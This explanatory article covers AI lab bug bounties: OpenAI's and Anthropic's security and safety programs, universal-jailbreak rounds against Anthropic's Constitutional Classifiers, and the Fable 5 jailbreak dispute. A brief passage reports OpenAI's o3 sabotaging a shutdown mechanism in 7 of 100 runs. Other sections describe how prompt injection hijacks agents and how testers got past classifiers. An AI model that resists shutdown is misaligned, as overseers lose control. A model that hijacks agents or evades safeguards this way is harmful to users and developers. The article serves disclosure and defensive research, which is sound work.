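# Bug bounty programs at frontier AI labs and the dispute over what they should cover

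## What do OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find?

A bug bounty is a standing offer, with published rules, to pay outsiders who report flaws in an organization's systems. Software companies have made such offers since the 1990s. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened one in April 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also runs one. Both took the format from conventional software security, where a flaw is usually a mistake in code or configuration that an engineer can find and fix.

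But the labs' main products are AI models, and users found a different kind of fault in those almost at once. The best known is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that it explains something its maker trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are faults in model behavior, meaning what a model says or does, rather than in the software and servers around it. Most of the argument about AI labs' bug bounties is over whether they should cover model behavior.

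### How a bounty works

A company first publishes a scope, which lists the systems outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. A researcher who finds something within that scope writes a report with the steps needed to reproduce it. During triage, someone repeats the steps, decides whether the flaw is real and new, rates its severity and passes it to the engineers who can fix it. Payment depends mostly on severity. A minor leak of technical detail might earn a few hundred dollars, while a way into other people's accounts might earn much more.

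Few companies run every part of a bug bounty program themselves. Platforms such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne host the rules, receive reports, handle payment and give companies access to many registered researchers. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd and Anthropic uses HackerOne.

Under the policy it posted on HackerOne on May 7, 2026, Anthropic pays only for the first of any duplicate reports, and pays once for vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. Reporters must supply a working proof of concept, meaning a demonstration that the flaw does what the report claims. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but reserves the right to close theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or were written by AI. This last rule addresses an industry-wide problem. GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its bounty program into public and private schemes in July 2026 after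 a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

Bug reports are harder for AI companies to triage because a chatbot can invent convincing evidence of a breach. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes telling OpenAI that ChatGPT had leaked other users' health and personal data. A screenshot of such data proves little by itself because the model may have hallucinated (made up) the data. By Uzonyi's account, the report was reopened before OpenAI validated it. It received a P1 rating, the highest on Bugcrowd's scale, and a $2,000 payment.

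### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI (2023) announced its program on April 11, with rewards from $200 for low-severity findings to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries". A single flaw usually earned between $200 and $6,500, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. The program covered ChatGPT, the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models), OpenAI's corporate accounts with outside vendors, and exposed API keys. It excluded social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and attacks that used stolen credentials. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* that hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours.

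Some of the newcomers were unsure what a bug was. In *OpenAI is now offering a Bug Bounty Program*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user asked whether biographical and historical inaccuracies counted, given that almost every query produced them. Another user replied by pasting in the program's list of exclusions. OpenAI would not pay for:

- jailbreaks and other safety bypasses
- getting the model to say bad things, to explain how to do bad things, or to write malicious code
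- hallucinations, including cases where the model pretends to reveal secrets or pretends to be a computer running code

Uzonyi's case helps explain the hallucination entry. A chatbot asked to act as a server may print a plausible list of files, and an excited user may think they have broken into a real server.

OpenAI sent all such reports to a separate model behavior feedback form because, it said, model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs". Much of the later dispute is about that claim. The one exception, in place from the start, was that a problem with the content of prompts and responses could still earn a reward if it also had a directly verifiable security impact on a service within the scope. For example, if a prompt made ChatGPT reveal another customer's real data, OpenAI could treat that as a security flaw, regardless of the attacker's method.

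OpenAI has since raised the rewards twice. In OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), published that March, the company announced changes to the program, chief among them a rise in the maximum award from $20,000 to $100,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. The second rise came at the start of November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, gave the new terms:

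- A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, the API or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, earns a base bounty of up to $30,000.
- An exceptional critical flaw earns a base bounty of up to $100,000.
- Bonuses for report quality, and for loyalty over five tiers, can lift the total to $172,000.

The headline figure overstates the increase in the top reward, because the base maximum stayed at its 2025 level and the other $72,000 is bonus. Lower rewards rose more. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings, which are the ones most researchers can hope to report, more than quadrupled on average.

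### A plain security bug: the Hacktron intrusion

In July 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, researchers at the security firm Hacktron, used Anthropic's Claude models to help them break into OpenAI. The intrusion became public that September and is the clearest recent example of what this program is meant to catch. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), published under the researchers' online handles, gives a timeline.

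The researchers began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on the open-source program Discourse. A flaw in how Discourse processed uploaded images let them take control of the forum's server. They then used a second flaw, in OpenAI's single sign-on system, which lets people use one login for several products. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, explained that this gave them access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum. One of those people was an OpenAI employee whose Codex account was connected to the company's internal code. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers had Codex open a harmless pull request, a proposed change to the code, in an internal repository. The whole effort took less than 72 hours.

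The flaw was in the login system, and no step required prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Codex opened the pull request, but it was following what looked like its own user's instructions. The repairs were also ordinary. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report, and Discourse had its own fix ready two days after learning of the problem.

The researchers reported the intrusion through the bounty program, filing with Bugcrowd on the morning of July 25, 2026. They reached the employee's account that afternoon, added the new evidence to the same report and then stopped testing. OpenAI paid them $6,500 on September 1 and commented that the program explicitly excluded testing of the forum and that the award recognized the flaw on OpenAI's side, "not the actions against Discourse."

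Even this textbook security bug was partly out of scope. In the 2023 forum thread, a user asked OpenAI to add the forum to the list of excluded sites because spam was already piling up. There are decent reasons to keep testers off software that another organization maintains, but doing so means that fewer people examine the software's connection to the company's own systems, which was the way in here.

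The public record of the case comes mostly from Hacktron. The Hacker News noted that, as of September 19, OpenAI had not publicly described the login flaw. The payment looks small beside the November terms. Hacktron called both flaws critical, and if OpenAI agreed about its own flaw, the new ranges might have allowed up to $30,000. OpenAI promised to top up awards only from the 30 days before the announcement, and Hacktron's was about a month too old. Hacktron also got a testing role out of the case. On November 6, OpenAI announced that the firm would test the connections between OpenAI's systems and third-party services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

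### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, four months before the Hacktron intrusion, OpenAI opened a second public program for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but do not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. The program covers three groups of issues and has a catch-all clause (OpenAI, 2026). The same staff triage reports to both programs and can move a report from one to the other.

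The first group concerns agents, AI systems that act for a user by browsing, sending messages or running code. The main problem in this group is prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that makes an agent act against its user. For example, an agent reading a web page might follow instructions planted there to forward the user's private files. OpenAI pays for reports of attacks that hijack a victim's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive information, if the behavior can be reproduced at least 50% of the time.

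The threshold exists because language models are partly random, so the same planted text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Conventional bugs seldom have this problem. But a threshold of half excludes attacks that could still have many victims. An attack that works one time in ten would hijack about a hundred agents if a thousand of them read the page.

OpenAI also accepts two kinds of reports about agents that misbehave without being hijacked. The first covers its agents performing a disallowed action on OpenAI's website at scale, and the second covers any other potentially harmful action if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. Researchers may also test connections made through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools and data) if they respect the third parties' terms.

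The second group is proprietary information. OpenAI pays for reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information related to reasoning, which presumably includes the steps its models work through before answering, which users do not see in full. Other leaks of company secrets also qualify.

The third group, account and platform integrity, has little to do with AI. It covers ways to bypass controls on automated use, manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to judge whether an account is trustworthy, and evade suspensions and bans. Flaws that give users access to features or data beyond their permissions belong in the security bounty instead.

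OpenAI may also pay, case by case, for flaws outside these groups if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In its 2023 rules, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues were not "discrete". It still applies that test but now accepts that some model behavior can pass it.

OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk. The examples it gave of what it does not want, a model using rude language or repeating information easily found with a search engine, are mild. The announcement does not make clear how OpenAI would handle a public report of a jailbreak with serious and demonstrable consequences. One passage excludes all jailbreaks, while another excludes general content-policy bypasses only if they have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact.

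Rewards in OpenAI's abuse and safety program are on a different scale from those in its security program. The top reward at launch was $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a report had to describe a severe, consistently reproducible issue and recommend clear steps to mitigate it. OpenAI keeps full discretion over the amounts.

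### Anthropic's security bounty

Anthropic ran its security bounty privately at first and opened it to the public on HackerOne in May 2026. The program covers the company's infrastructure and code. The policy puts model content and responses out of scope and names the same three things that OpenAI had listed in 2023: jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to email those to a separate address. The address contains the words "model bug bounty", but the policy attaches no reward to what people send there. (Anthropic has paid for some jailbreaks through separate programs.)

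Anthropic's policy does not mention prompt injection by name and has no counterpart to OpenAI's category for hijacked agents. The closest it comes is a set of notes on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which normally asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic accepts reports of ways around that permission step, but warns that it is already working on a broader fix and will probably close many of them as duplicates. If a user has set the agent's edits to be accepted automatically, and other software on the machine then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility.

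The two companies also treat new products differently. OpenAI plans short campaigns that offer bonuses for testing newly launched features. Anthropic classes flaws in research previews and beta releases as "non-core" for the first month, which presumably means lower pay. The only sum in Anthropic's policy is a discretionary $100 for reports that lead to a change in security documentation or to a fix by a third party.

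Anthropic's testing rules would also have prohibited the second half of the Hacktron intrusion, because researchers may not compromise accounts other than their own.

| Program | Public since | Pays for | Excludes | Top reward | Who may join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | April 2023 | Security flaws in ChatGPT, the API, Codex and other company systems | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations without a verifiable security impact; social engineering | $172,000 with bonuses (November 2026) | Public, through Bugcrowd |
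| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls; other flaws case by case | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses without demonstrable impact | $7,500 (at launch) | Public, by application through Bugcrowd |
| Anthropic security bounty | May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code, including Claude Code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations; social engineering | None stated in the policy | Public, through HackerOne, except people under sanctions or living in countries under US sanctions |

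## How does a bounty for universal jailbreaks work, and what has it found?

While OpenAI's public rules excluded jailbreaks, Anthropic was already paying a small invited group on HackerOne to report safety problems in its released models. In August 2024, it announced a narrower offer in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. It would pay up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The offer covered high-risk fields such as cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons.

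Anthropic had a practical reason not to pay for every jailbreak, since it would have received many reports of something it already knew. Michael Sellitto, its head of global affairs, said there was broad recognition that every deployed model could be jailbroken to some extent, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*.

Universal jailbreaks are also more dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a non-expert trying to build a weapon needs detailed help with nearly every step and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. In its simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step process is about 0.6%. The paper offers the model only as an illustration, and real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

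### Why the questions are fixed in advance

Researchers applied by August 16, 2024, and Anthropic chose whom to invite through HackerOne. It gave those it picked access to an unreleased safeguard, along with instructions and feedback. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions.

Fixed questions make reports easier to assess. If someone reported only that Claude "will help with chemical weapons", Anthropic would have to work out what help the model gave, whether a search engine gives the same help, and whether the jailbreak can be repeated. When everyone attacks the same list of questions, each report can give a score, such as seven out of ten, which Anthropic can check by running the jailbreak again. Anthropic can also pay in proportion to the score and use scores to compare safeguards.

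In the first round, Anthropic used a grading model to decide whether a jailbreak had produced an adequate answer to each question. Anthropic put each question to a "helpful-only" model, a version trained without refusals, and used AI to turn its replies into a checklist of key information. The grading model then scored each jailbroken answer against the checklist. An answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the helpful-only replies. For most of the program, testers could submit once, learn which answers had passed and try once more.

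### The first round

The bounty tested an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. To train them, Anthropic writes a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then has an AI model generate many examples of each. One classifier checks the user's request. Another repeatedly scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway.

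Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced testers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Anthropic usually says they spent over 3,000 hours. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

The testers submitted 113 reports on ten forbidden questions. No report had answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine had more than six answers at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report had more than five answers, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000 because rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

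The scores are less reliable than they look. Many of the highest-scoring jailbreaks exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that earned points through sheer volume, and Sharma and colleagues think these jailbreaks were much less useful than their scores suggest. The questions also varied a lot in difficulty. Only four reports got past the safeguard on the hardest question, while more than 30 did on the easiest, so a company could make the same safeguard look stronger or weaker by changing the questions.

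One report at first seemed to describe a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. Anthropic traced the result to an implementation error, which let up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count the report as a universal jailbreak, since the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the classifier, but a real attacker would not care whether the classifier or its implementation had failed. The error was an ordinary software bug, and it was discovered only because people were attacking the model's behavior.

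The prototype was also far too strict to release. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless. An updated version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and increased the computation required by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but the paid testers had not attacked that version.

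### The public demo of February 2025

A public test ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, invited anyone to try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. This was presumably the updated system, whose constitution also covered chemical weapons.

Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 passed the first level, so the count probably leaves out people who failed it.

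Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two:

- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, used one universal jailbreak and won the $20,000 prize.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline. It needed substantial changes for some questions, and for the last one Senft-Grupp had to supply parts of the answer.
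- Valen Tagliabue, who was the first to finish and won the $10,000 prize, and Andres Aldana each used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

Anthropic also gave Senft-Grupp and Aldana unplanned prizes, bringing the total to $55,000. All four entrants got the same eight answers, but a universal jailbreak would probably work again on a ninth question, while someone relying on several narrow ones might have to start over.

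Anthropic argued that the demo was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in practice it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. Both points seem fair, but the demo still showed that the first round's result did not hold for a different group attacking a different version.

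### Later rounds on weapons questions

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened another private round, offering up to $25,000 for a universal CBRN jailbreak of updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The round ended on May 18. Four days later, Anthropic moved the testers to a new program on Claude Opus 4.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported bounty results for four safeguards. The models and rewards match those of these rounds and their successors. Each round used eight questions and the same pass mark of half the detail.

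| Safeguard | Model guarded | Queries by testers | Attacks that got six or more answers | Attacks that got all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, stronger second check | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
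| Same, with a first check that reads the model's internal activity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The bounties found five universal jailbreaks. The four on Claude 3.7 Sonnet took an average of 27 hours each by the testers' own estimates, and the one on Opus 4 took 100 hours. The refusal rates in these rounds were far below the prototype's 44%, so the rounds are much better evidence about safeguards that a company might use.

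For the last two safeguards, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted money from partial successes to universal jailbreaks. It also paid a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model would give, because testers in the first round had no reason to go beyond 50%.

Even a successful jailbreak may leave an attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A non-expert would struggle to spot the extra mistakes. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

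### Claude Fable 5 and cybersecurity

By June 2026 Anthropic's main worry had widened to include hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities and new classifiers to keep the public from using those abilities. Testers in an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The announcement gives neither the number of testers nor their pay, so this result is harder to judge than the earlier ones. According to the announcement, the UK government's AI Security Institute had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

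As with the 2024 prototype, some of the protection came from blocking harmless requests. Fable 5 handed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and for the time being these included most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Three days after the launch, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend the model. The company said then that governments, private firms and its own staff had tested it for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak but that someone probably would eventually. None was known by June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When the model returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, universal or not.

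For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) describes tests by contracted firms instead of a bounty. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions, its testers produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but only by combining Fable 5.1's output with the work of a weaker model. A bounty that scores only one model's answers could miss exploits produced this way.

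### OpenAI's private campaigns on biological risk

OpenAI's private campaigns also target universal jailbreaks. In the first campaign, on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked for a single prompt that would get all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions answered from a clean chat. It offered $25,000 to the first to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same task and rewards but also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. OpenAI invited vetted specialists and took applications from others, who had to submit a track record and a 150-word plan. All participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

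OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened that April, shortened the task to five questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into a standing private program for GPT-5.6 and later models and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

None of these announcements includes a result. OpenAI may have offered the higher reward because nobody had won, or because it wanted more people to try. It is hard to learn anything about the safeguards from these campaigns without knowing at least how many people tested them, how many hours they spent and their best score.

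OpenAI's rules differ from Anthropic's in ways that would affect a result. OpenAI tests models that are already in use. It reserves the main reward for one prompt that works from a clean chat, whereas Anthropic's definition for Fable 5 also includes scripts and other software around the model. A prompt that won under OpenAI's rule would be unusually easy to reuse, but a round with no winner would be weaker evidence about attackers willing to write software. In the campaigns on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, only the first winner received full payment, which gives a researcher who starts late less reason to try.

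### What a round without a universal jailbreak shows

A round with no winner shows that a particular group, working for a certain time and for certain pay, did not meet that bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. This is useful to a company trying to make jailbreaks slow and expensive, but it is weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

Testers in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 round spent an estimated 1,736 hours, sent 198,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak. Testing of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet safeguard had found four in 695,000 queries. At that rate, a round of 198,000 queries would find about one on average, and none roughly a third of the time. This is only a rough guide because queries are not independent draws, but the absence of a universal jailbreak is by itself only weak evidence that the newer safeguard is better. The number of lesser breaks is somewhat stronger evidence,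 because testers found one where the old rate would predict nearly four.

What a bounty finds depends on the testers' skill as well as their hours. No bounty tester found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage safeguard on Opus 4, but experts working outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The first round's $95,000 comes to about $20 per estimated hour of work. Some testers surely earned much more, but the average is low for skilled security work, and a criminal group or a government might have far more to gain from a jailbreak.

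The result also depends on how strictly Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues define it in a footnote as one that works on a majority of target questions, but their headline result is about jailbreaks that work on all eight. Under the looser definition, the one serious break of the Sonnet 4.5 safeguard would count as universal.

Different definitions also help explain why 0DIN's results seem to contradict Anthropic's account of Fable 5. 0DIN, a bounty program that also pays for jailbreaks, tests each new model against its catalog of known ones. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on the day it launched. Both claims can be true, because 0DIN counts each technique that works, while Anthropic was looking for a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. Some of the 11 may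 also concern subjects that Fable 5's new classifiers do not cover. Hall does not say what each one unlocked, so the count does not show how dangerous they were.

0DIN's comparison with older models is more favorable to Anthropic. The same catalog produced 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. Part of the drop to 11 on Fable 5 may be due to incomplete testing, since the model's suspension cut 0DIN's work short and Hall expected the number to rise. Known techniques are also the easiest for a developer to train against, so the trend probably overstates how much harder it has become to invent a new one.

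## Should model behavior count as a vulnerability?

0DIN and Anthropic count jailbreaks differently because they disagree about which ones matter. Other people dispute whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability at all. The label matters in practice because companies routinely rate and fix vulnerabilities, and often pay the people who find them.

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it did not count model behavior as a vulnerability. A Bugcrowd post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) argued that model safety issues are not discrete bugs, that developers cannot fix them directly, and that addressing them often takes substantial research. In the same article, Melissa Bischoping of the security firm Tanium said that companies keep scopes narrow so they can follow up on every report they accept.

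The Chinese AI company DeepSeek gave a similar answer in March 2025. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US-sponsored body at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, had told the company about a jailbreak. DeepSeek replied that its model had hallucinated the secret settings it seemed to reveal, so nothing had leaked. It called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability", but promised to keep improving the model's protections.

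CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#667211 anyway the following month. The note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), covers one jailbreak that worked on eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and another that worked on seven of them. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but it was concerned that almost the same wording worked on every service, which suggested a weakness common to the industry. Individual companies' bounties are poorly suited to such a flaw because each company pays only for problems in its own products.

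Some people wanted bounties to cover a broad range of model behavior well before chatbots were popular. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers try bounties for bias and safety problems, because outsiders had too little incentive to look for these problems and no formal way to report them. It also warned that some problems would be hard to find even with a bounty.

OpenAI and Anthropic now hold a position in between. OpenAI's 2026 safety program can pay for model behavior that causes material harm, and OpenAI also looks for a discrete remedy when a flaw falls outside the program's listed categories. Anthropic judges a jailbreak mainly by how much it unlocks. It considers jailbreaks minor if they unlock only requests it blocks out of caution, usually rates those that unlock one specific harmful behavior as low to moderate severity, and is most concerned about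 universal jailbreaks. These tests can give different results because a universal jailbreak might have no discrete remedy, while a narrow one might be easy to block.

### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models went offline because of a disagreement over the severity of one jailbreak. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

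The US government learned of Amazon's report, and on June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the administration described the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". By that account, the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public.

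Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. It also tested whether other models could match what Amazon's researchers had done with the jailbreak. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

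Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and had needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts. She did not think they had bypassed a guardrail. She argued that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at finding bugs, fixing them and testing the fixes, which defenders need it to do.

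CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter against the controls. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The letter is weak evidence about the jailbreak itself because, according to Moussouris, the other signatories had not read the paper. The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on severity, but most of it comes from Anthropic and an expert it consulted.

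### Can a company fix behavior?

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 claim that such problems cannot be directly fixed. Anthropic had a remedy for a specific behavior in use within three weeks of a report. But the remedy has a side effect that software patches seldom have. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris pointed out in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that she had predicted this.

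She seems to have been right about what a fix would sacrifice, even though the technique turned out to be blockable. When OpenAI repaired the login flaw that Hacktron found, honest users lost nothing useful. With the jailbreak, the unwanted behavior was so similar to a useful one that Anthropic could not block it without losing some of the useful behavior too. Anthropic accepted that loss to block a technique that, by its own account, exposed only routine defensive work. The export controls presumably influenced that decision more than the severity of the jailbreak did.

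The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, and people can always look for another. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof rules out a complete fix for jailbreaks, but software companies have never had a complete fix for bugs either, and they still find individual reports worth paying for.

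Developers can also make jailbreaks much harder without preventing them completely. The non-profit FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a large gap would be hard to explain if developers could do little about jailbreaks.

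### Can triage staff reproduce the reports and keep up with them?

A model's outputs vary, so someone who fails to reproduce a report cannot tell whether the report was wrong or the attempt was unlucky. A program can address this by measuring how often the behavior occurs, as OpenAI does with its 50% threshold for hijacked agents.

That works well for common behavior but less well for rare behavior. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. At that rate, someone who ran the test ten times would have about a 48% chance of seeing no sabotage. A company can run the test hundreds of times instead, at some expense. But a threshold of half the runs would exclude this behavior, and a model that resists shutdown 7% of the time seems worth knowing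 about.

The volume of reports is harder to deal with. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source software, citing a rise in automated submissions. Google said in a statement that the "vast majority" were not valid (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

*Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) describes the stricter rules Google tried before the shutdown. In March, Google raised the standard of proof for reports of memory corruption in its most important projects. Researchers had to reproduce the bug with an existing automated test or point to a fix that the project had already accepted. In April, Google stopped paying for product flaws in less important projects. Neither change was enough. Google has promised an update in early 2027 but has not given a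 date for reopening.

If Google cannot keep up with reports about code, a company that invited reports about everything its models say might fall much further behind, because anyone can produce a chat log and somebody then has to judge whether it shows real harm. Google's experience is only an analogy, though. The excess reports went to a program for conventional software flaws, so excluding model behavior would not have prevented them. Google directed researchers to its other bounties, including one for AI products.

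Companies can also automate part of the checking, as Anthropic did with its grading model, but only for harms they have already written questions about.

The Internet Bug Bounty pays for flaws in widely used open-source software. It stopped taking submissions in spring 2026 because AI-assisted researchers were finding flaws faster than maintainers could repair them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Better filtering would not have prevented this, because a program in that position has to decide which valid reports to handle first. The industry had no agreed way to do that for jailbreaks.

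### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Software security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks have no equivalent system, so the people who report them often argue with companies about severity. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that although labs listen to FAR.AI, they contest the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

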